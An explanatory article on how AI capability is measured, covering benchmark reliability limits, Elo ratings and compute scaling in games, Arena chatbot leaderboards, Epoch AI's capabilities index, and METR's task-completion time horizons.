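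*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 runs, compares short and long tasks. Every model succeeded less often on the longest tasks than on the shortest, as one would expect if long tasks are chains of steps that can each fail. The ranking of the models also changed. Llama 4 Maverick solved 40% of the short tasks but none of the long ones, where it did worse than Mistral Nemo, a far smaller model. But on structured document tasks, a score that gives partial credit was 0.81 at both lengths. A nine of reliability on short tasks may therefore not carry over to long ones, and the effect of length depends on the kind of work.

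### How many nines a test can show

Wrong answer keys limit how many nines a test can measure. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 99%, or two nines. A model that cuts its true error rate from 1% to 0.1% gains a full nine, but its measured error falls only from about 2% to 1.1%, or about a quarter of a nine. Errors were much more common in the original τ-bench. An earlier study had found them in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. When they compared the two sets, they found significantly higher accuracy on the clean tasks. Agents also seemed better calibrated on those tasks, because a wrong key makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident.

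Small samples also limit how many nines a test can establish. If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ independent attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A perfect score on GAIA's 165 tasks would establish only about 1.7 nines, and a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks not quite one. Demonstrating four nines would take about 30,000 flawless attempts, and meeting the aviation target by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

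A test with few tasks can miss a kind of request that an agent gets wrong every time, and repeating the tasks does not fix this. Five runs of 26 tasks give 130 results, which help to show whether the agent is consistent, but they all come from the same 26 tasks.

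## Elo ratings: strength measured by winning

A fixed test barely distinguishes two systems that both get almost everything right, but a contest still can, because each system faces an opponent instead of a list of questions. The usual score for contests is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players.

### Winning odds on a logarithmic scale

If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the expected score of player $i$ is

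$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For a player 100 points ahead, the power of ten is $10^{-0.25}$, or 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, which is 64%. For a player 400 points ahead it is 1/1.1, or 91%, which means odds of ten to one. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction.

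The formula comes from an older way of describing contests, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength $\gamma$:

$$E_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

Fogelson and colleagues credit Toby Ord with a simple picture of this. Each player holds $\gamma$ lottery tickets and a single draw picks the winner, so a player with 300 tickets beats one with 100 three times in four. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\gamma_i$ gives $1/(1+\gamma_j/\gamma_i)$. This equals Elo's formula if $\gamma_j/\gamma_i = 10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}$, and therefore, apart from an arbitrary constant,

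$$r_i = 400\log_{10}\gamma_i$$

Multiplying a player's strength by ten adds 400 points to their Elo rating, and doubling that strength adds about 120. Elo is therefore an interval scale, while strength is a ratio scale because a player with zero strength would lose every game.

Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that if a rating rises by $c$ points with every tenfold increase in compute, strength follows a power law, $\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = c/400$. If $c$ is 240, every doubling of compute adds the same 72 Elo points. Over three doublings, the player's strength goes from 100 tickets to 152, 230 and 348, so each doubling adds more tickets than the last. For each additional unit of compute, Elo shows diminishing returns, and so does strength as long as $\alpha$ is below one.

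### Compute in board games

The best evidence on Elo and compute comes from older research on board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, in which the first player to connect two opposite sides of the board wins. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had the snapshots play each other, with 1,024 games per pair.

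On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute until it leveled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones summed up the climb as a rule that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, which is the lottery again, with $\alpha = 1$. Neumann and Gros calculate that the exponent in Jones's data was about 1.3. Strength in Hex therefore grew faster than compute, so each additional unit of raw compute added more strength than the one before, even though it added fewer Elo points.

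Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. They repeated each training run six times. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute. They do not know why Elo rises so much faster with compute in Hex, but they suggest the type of game or the design of the networks could be responsible.

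*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of chess and Go programs with the computing power they used while playing. Its data cover 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 observations of Go programs since 1990.

| Game | Type of compute | Elo points per tenfold increase | Exponent of strength | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
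|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Chess programs | Playing | 242 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Go programs | Playing | 246 | 0.62 | 60% |

Compute accounts for 88% of the variation in the chess ratings and 49% in the Go ratings. But newer programs had better algorithms as well as more compute, so some of the gains attributed to compute may have come from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues mention a study in which a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, a level that IBM's Deep Blue reached only several years later, with far more computing power. Deep Blue's designers expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points, which is probably closer to the effect of compute alone.

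Ratings do not always rise smoothly with resources. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), agents that played Checkers and Oware got better as their networks grew, then got worse. They had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings. The larger networks had become better on common late-game positions but worse on early positions that mattered more.

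### Elo without an opponent

Many tasks have no opponent, only a reward such as points in a video game. The size of the reward may not track learning closely, because designers often set it by rule of thumb. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) instead rated agents as if they had played against each other. They trained agents on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with monsters and dungeons. Each agent played the same 1,024 computer-generated versions of its game alone. For each version, the researchers compared every pair of agents and counted the one with the higher reward as the winner, or recorded a draw if the rewards were equal. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results and set the rating of a random player to zero.

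For runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, the best ratings fitted straight lines against the logarithm of training compute:

$$\text{Starpilot: } 241\log_{10}C - 3186 \qquad \text{Craftax: } 224\log_{10}C - 1987$$

At 10¹⁸ operations, the lines' forecasts were off by 41 and 45 points, or about six percentage points in the chance of winning. Similar lines fitted to the average reward gave worse forecasts, especially in Craftax. At 10¹⁹ operations, both Elo forecasts were about 80 points too high. The last tenfold increase in compute added 202 points in Starpilot but only 98 in Craftax, less than half the fitted slope. Some of the shortfall could come from model size, because the researchers forecast the best size for the largest runs instead of searching for it. One tenfold increase is too little evidence to show that the curve is flattening.

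Zheng and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Hilton and colleagues to rate an agent by the least compute needed to train one that performs equally well. That measure always rises in proportion to compute, so it cannot be used to forecast performance.

Elo has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the margin of victory. An agent that earns one point more than its rival on every version of a game wins every contest, so its Elo lead has no limit. If it earned a hundred points more on 64% of the versions and a hundred fewer on the rest, it would lead by only 100 Elo points. The Elo gap between two agents therefore depends on how much their results vary across versions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are relative to a closed league and have no direct meaning for the task.

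### Where the ratings break down

Elo ratings must eventually stop rising in a game that can be played perfectly. The AlphaZero agents in Connect Four followed a log-linear trend until they were within ten Elo points of a perfect player. The plateau after that reflects the rules of Connect Four and doesn't show whether AlphaZero had reached the limit of its ability to learn.

Frequent draws shrink rating gaps well before engines reach perfect play. If one chess engine wins 2% of its games against another and draws the rest, it scores 51% and leads by only 7 points. If draws did not count, its lead would be infinite. Organisers of engine tournaments often start games from unbalanced positions to get more decisive results, but this also changes the skill that the rating measures.

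Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. Jones notes that Elo assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors would all have the same rating, so Elo would predict even odds in games whose winner is certain. Thompson and colleagues give the chess engine Stockfish a rating of 3547, against a peak of 2882 for the strongest human player, Magnus Carlsen. The formula predicts that Carlsen would score about 2% of the points against Stockfish, but few games test that prediction because top engines mostly play each other.

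Luck compresses the Elo scale. If a coin toss decides half the rounds of a game and skill decides the other half, a player who would lead by 200 points on skill alone leads by only 92. Even a player who wins every round of skill scores only 75%, a lead of 191 points. Longer contests stretch the scale, so a lead of 100 points in single games becomes about 150 if only the winner of a best-of-three match counts. If Elo rises faster with compute in one game than in another, that is therefore weak evidence that compute adds more skill there.

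### Votes on chatbots

Chatbot leaderboards use the same mathematics to rank models by popularity. On the best-known site, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The usual method, described in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), counts a tie as half a win for each model. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) notes that a tie therefore pulls the two ratings together.

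A vote for one answer shows that a visitor preferred it, but not by how much or whether it was any good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among the same voters over time. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level, so voters had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

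The average rating of the models on the site rose by 245 points over the whole period. Chen and colleagues calculate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last. This suggests that visitors were no more satisfied, despite the large rise in ratings.

Voters also respond to style. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four features of each answer to the Bradley-Terry regression: its length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The resulting ratings estimate each model's odds of winning when the two answers are similar in style. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the others. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and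 Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS concedes that the correction may also remove real quality, because some answers are longer because they explain more.

Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *RSI Arena* also re-estimated the effect of length from two new rounds of votes, which gave coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394. Their margins of error are wide and overlap, so the right size of the length correction is still uncertain.

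Companies can also raise a rating without improving a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. In the paper's simulations, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the top score. Arena now labels an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its public release.

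The comparisons behind Arena's ratings keep changing. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These prompts tend to be longer and harder. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage, so Arena added corrections for both. Ratings from before and after the change do not measure quite the same thing.

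Even a perfectly stable leaderboard would measure the odds that voters prefer a model's answers, not how much ability the model has. In July 2025 data that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* uses as an example, the top model led the tenth by 63 points, so voters would prefer its answer about 59% of the time. The top model could be slightly better on every prompt, or much better on a few difficult ones and no better on the rest.

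If two models answer half of all prompts equally well, chance decides the votes on that half, like the coin tosses in the game of luck. A model that won every vote on the other half would still lead by only 191 points. As models improve, they may answer more everyday prompts equally well, and gains in Elo would shrink even if progress on hard prompts continued at the same pace. Arena's Expert leaderboard uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts and separates the models more sharply. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked models working as agents on users' votes and on behaviour such as whether users download the files an agent produces.

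## Capability indexes fitted to many benchmarks

The mathematics of Elo ratings also works when the opponent is an exam question instead of another player. Psychologists use it this way in item response theory to compare people who sat different exams. Epoch AI applies the same theory to benchmarks because models have improved too much for any one test to cover them all.

### From exam questions to one scale

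Suppose Anna scores 70% on an easy exam and Ben scores 50% on a hard one. To compare them, item response theory gives each person an ability and each question (or item) a difficulty on the same scale. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. The slope of that curve is the question's discrimination. A question with high discrimination separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it, but does little to distinguish among people far below it or among people far above it. Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the actual answers.

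Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as a single question, because developers often don't publish results for individual questions. In the index's own notation, the S-curve they fit to benchmark scores is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\text{score}(m,b)$ is the share of benchmark $b$ that model $m$ gets right, $C_m$ is the model's capability, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The function $\sigma$, which turns a capability gap into a score, is the link function. Solving for capability gives

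$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the score.

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the programming test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Suppose one model scores 30% on WeirdML and another scores 80% on ARC-AGI. The log-odds of 30% are −0.85, and dividing by 0.08 puts the first model 10.6 points below the difficulty, at 134.8. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, and dividing by 0.21 puts the second model 6.6 points above the difficulty, at 152.0. The second model is about 17 points more capable, although the two models took different tests. If the first model had scored 30% on ARC-AGI instead, the gap would be less than 11 points.

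The difficulties and slopes are estimated from models tested on several benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easier one, a newer model scores 88% on the easier and 12% on the harder, and the newest scores 50% on the harder. The middle model is two units above the old one and two below the newest, so the old and newest models are four units apart. Testing the same models on several benchmarks also makes it possible to estimate the benchmarks' relative slopes. If two models differ by one unit of log-odds on one benchmark and three on another, the second benchmark has three times the slope.

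Ho and colleagues fitted a capability scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They did not use release dates or compute in the fit. Because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The same two models score 130 and 150 on the public Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so one unit in the original study equals roughly 24 points on the public index.

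A single number works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) does not settle whether this is because of an underlying general ability or because companies work on every subject before each release. But Claude models do better than their index score predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. In May 2026 Alexander Barry of Epoch AI reported that Claude models were still stronger in software than their general score implied, while their weakness in mathematics might be shrinking.

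### What compute adds to the index

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had already connected a general measure of capability to compute, with the aim of predicting performance without training an expensive series of models. According to Ho and colleagues, the method reduces many benchmark scores to a few principal components, which are weighted sums that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Within certain model families, these components rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

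Ho and colleagues found that their index also rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope of that line overstates what compute does by itself. To isolate compute, the researchers compared models of different sizes that shared the same training methods and data. They fitted

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

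where $F_m$ is training compute, $k$ is the return to compute and $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta and with four models each.

| Family | $k$ | Index points per tenfold increase in compute | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | about 10 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | about 11 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
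| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | about 7 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The average $k$ of 0.168 corresponds to about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 2.8 per doubling. The log-linear shape is partly an assumption, because Ho and colleagues expected a straight line within each family and four models are too few to test it well.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, slightly more than half the total, which leaves roughly 0.25 for growth in compute. The compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year, compared with about 2.8 in the earlier study of text prediction.

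The split between compute and software is very uncertain because it depends on $k$. If more compute improves capability only a little, as in the LLaMA 3.1 family, software must explain more of the progress. The three families together are consistent with anything from no gain in efficiency to a 50-fold gain each year. Estimating $k$ from all models at once gives a 2.7-fold gain a year for the leading models, while a regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold. Comparing individual models is even less reliable. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute, and extrapolating from that pair would imply a $5^{12}$-fold gain, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

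Compute figures are also scarce for closed models, according to a reply under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The estimate of $k$ therefore comes from open models that predate the spread of long written reasoning. Better algorithms might also raise $k$, so that each doubling of compute adds more than before. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this, and their equation assumes that $k$ is constant.

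### The acceleration of 2024

To look for changes of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two joined line segments to the scores of models that set a record on release. The segments meet in April 2024, where growth rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. At the average $k$, the extra 0.34 units correspond to a further sevenfold increase in effective compute every year. However, the method often gives false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it produced a false detection 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data series.

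Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set records. Growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of about 90%. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.3 to 3.1. After a penalty for its extra parameters, a line with a change in slope fit better than a straight one in 80 to 90% of resamples. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

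Neither analysis compared the bent line with a smooth curve. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break. In April 2026, it therefore fitted eight kinds of curve to four metrics: its general index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematical ability and an index built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

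Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described them best, one for reasoning models, such as o1, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the growth rate remains uncertain and extrapolations could differ widely. On WeirdML, a single straight line performed best.

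The 90% interval for the bend in the general index ends in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, in September. The fitting method may explain why the estimate is so early. It forces the two segments to meet, so a sudden jump in scores would push the estimated bend earlier. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a jump of about three points in September would be enough to move the estimated bend back to April.

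Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. A plot of the index against training compute leaves this out, so part of the acceleration may come from extra inference compute instead of a higher return to training compute.

### How the link function sets the spacing

All of these slopes depend on the link function. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the spacing of the index comes from the choice of link function and not from the data. With the logistic link, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% is three. Lewis compares this with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because test designers fit the scores to a bell curve.

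The last column below shows the effect of using a different link, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, for the invented models with 20-token answers. This link matches the Gompertz curve that their accuracy followed.

| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Accuracy | Capability, logistic link | Capability, Gompertz link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | −4.0 | −1.4 |
| 100 | 14% | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| 1,000 | 37% | −0.5 | 0.0 |
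| 10,000 | 61% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 78% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 88% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 94% | 2.7 | 2.8 |

With the Gompertz link, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.7 units. With the logistic link, the first tenfold increase adds 2.1 units and the last adds 0.7, so returns diminish even when compute is measured on a log scale. The two links differ mostly at very low scores. Epoch AI limits this problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

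Benchmark data do little to identify the right link. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Lewis considers the choice between such links a fairly minor problem. Even the models' ranks correlate at about 0.97 with their index scores, so a plot of all the models would look much the same with ranks in place of scores. The general upward trend therefore probably doesn't depend much on the link, but a bend that rests on 17 models could.

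Lewis objects more strongly to the assumption that the link between capability and score differs across benchmarks only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores would determine only the order of the models, because one could apply a monotone rescaling to every capability and reshape each benchmark's link to match without changing the predicted scores.

Epoch AI's *FAQ*, by contrast, describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140. Many people were more impressed by the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet Ho and colleagues put the first at about 0.6 units and the second at about 1.0. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less striking, or that the scores of early models are unreliable. Lewis's simpler explanation is that nothing ties the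 units to how impressive a model seems.

Epoch AI also says that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When the index launched, about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady growth of 15.5 points a year therefore corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

### Faster models or sharper tests

Lewis suspects that changes in the tests produced some or all of the 2024 acceleration. Designers build benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies were training models for those tasks. Lewis found that the slopes of these benchmarks were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure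 that pulls the slopes towards zero.

WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration, which fits this account. In the mathematics index, the only component from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the others. Lewis thinks the bend looks smaller in this index than in the general one, which might match the smaller change in slopes, but admits that knowing the theory's prediction may have influenced this impression.

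Errors in the estimated slopes could create an apparent acceleration. Steeper slopes alone would not, because the formula for capability divides by the slope. Suppose new tests are really twice as steep as old ones, but the fit estimates them as only 1.5 times as steep. Steady progress would then seem to speed up by a third when models moved to the new tests. A speed-up of that size is at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and well below its central estimate of 85 to 90%. The twofold figure may itself be too high, since fits without regularization are more sensitive to noise. The current version of the index estimates from the data how much slopes vary between benchmarks, which should reduce this kind of error but does not rule it out.

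A change in the mix of skills is harder to correct. Suppose knowledge and reasoning each improve by one unit a year until 2024. Reasoning then improves by two units a year, while knowledge continues at one. An index that always weights the two equally would rise 50% faster after 2024, but an index whose newer tests measured only reasoning would rise 100% faster. The acceleration in reasoning would be real, but the second index would exaggerate how general it was. Epoch AI raises a similar concern about its own result, because the three metrics that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

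Lewis offers a related explanation for the break in METR's trend. METR combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and progress sped up at about the score where the short tasks end, roughly 25%. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, as tasks with many steps tend to, steady progress would appear to speed up at that score. METR's data would then not independently confirm the bend in Epoch AI's index, since both would come from a switch to tests of reasoning.

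The dates in Epoch AI's published data do not fit this very well. GPT-4 already averaged 36% on METR's tasks in March 2023, and no listed model exceeded 40% until June 2024. If the join was at 25% in that version of the test, models had passed it more than a year before their scores began rising quickly. But METR has since revised its tasks, so the join may be at a different score in the version Lewis used.

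Lewis concedes that the evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be sharper, and the fit may have corrected for this properly. The fitted slopes of older benchmarks may also be shallow only because recent models score near the ceiling, where the slope is hard to estimate.

Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and got a median growth rate of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that companies had advertised than on others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they added data from before 2023, they still found an acceleration of about 1.7 times in mid-2024. These results make it less likely that a few unusual benchmarks or selective reporting explain the overall trend. But random subsets keep the same tilt towards newer reasoning tests, so this check does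 not address Lewis's objection.

The WeirdML result is also ambiguous. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning models gained less there because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate change of pace with confidence.

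The dispute affects how companies monitor current progress. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an internal Anthropic version of the index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Anthropic uses it to test for acceleration by dividing a later slope by an earlier one. Most of the benchmarks were below Claude Mythos Preview's level, which made its score more uncertain. According to Globaia, METR also used Anthropic's version for the benchmark trend in its November 2026 assessment of the company.

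A more direct test of Lewis's explanation would be to refit the index using only benchmarks published before April 2024 and check whether the bend still appears. Many of those benchmarks are too easy for recent models, so the result would depend heavily on the few that were still hard at the time, such as ARC-AGI from 2019 and the science test GPQA Diamond from 2023.

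## Task-completion time horizon and its relation to compute

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same S-curve as Epoch AI's index, but its units are independent of the models' scores. Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from how often models solve it, whereas METR measures difficulty by how long skilled people take to do the task. The result is in minutes and hours, which makes it easy to understand but also easy to misread.

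### Timing people, then testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 are software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

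The researchers first had professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human times and estimated the length themselves.

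AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. A program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the pass mark was set at human performance. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in Epoch AI's index, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. If $\beta$ is 0.8, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds 75% of the time on half-hour tasks and 25% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

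### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans. Many people misread it as the length of time a model can work unattended, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A series of short tasks also doesn't count as a long one, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks.

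The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR times are also new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the agents' success fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. If that ratio were the same for all tasks, using maintainers' times would lower every horizon by the same factor and not change the doubling time.

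### Doubling times and the newest horizons

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). It doubled every 207 days over that period (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The horizon curves steeply upwards when plotted against calendar time, while its logarithm is close to a straight line.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89, even though the models had not changed. On the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by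 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the slope between them steeper.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
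| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from Time Horizon 1.1. They predate a March 2026 correction, described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less.

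The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is over a year of progress at four months per doubling. It is this wide because the suite had almost run out of tasks that the model could not do. If a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and there are no longer tasks to try, the fitted curve reaches 50% at 25 hours with $\beta$ at 1.2 and at 45 hours with $\beta$ at 0.8, and the data barely constrain $\beta$. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimates that the best models of early 2026 could reliably do all but a dozen or so of the tasks. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very noisy.

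METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Time Horizon 1.1 can still show that the strongest models of late 2026 have time horizons longer than about two working days, but not which of them is ahead or by how much.

METR released new evaluations in November. They include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on these evaluations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast was a horizon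 of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

METR no longer measures capability by time horizon alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also use METR's own capability index in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also used a capability index in its November assessment of Anthropic. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects this to continue, because METR might soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

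### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes counts as the same improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Task difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose roughly in line with the logarithm. The first tenfold jump is therefore much easier than the second.

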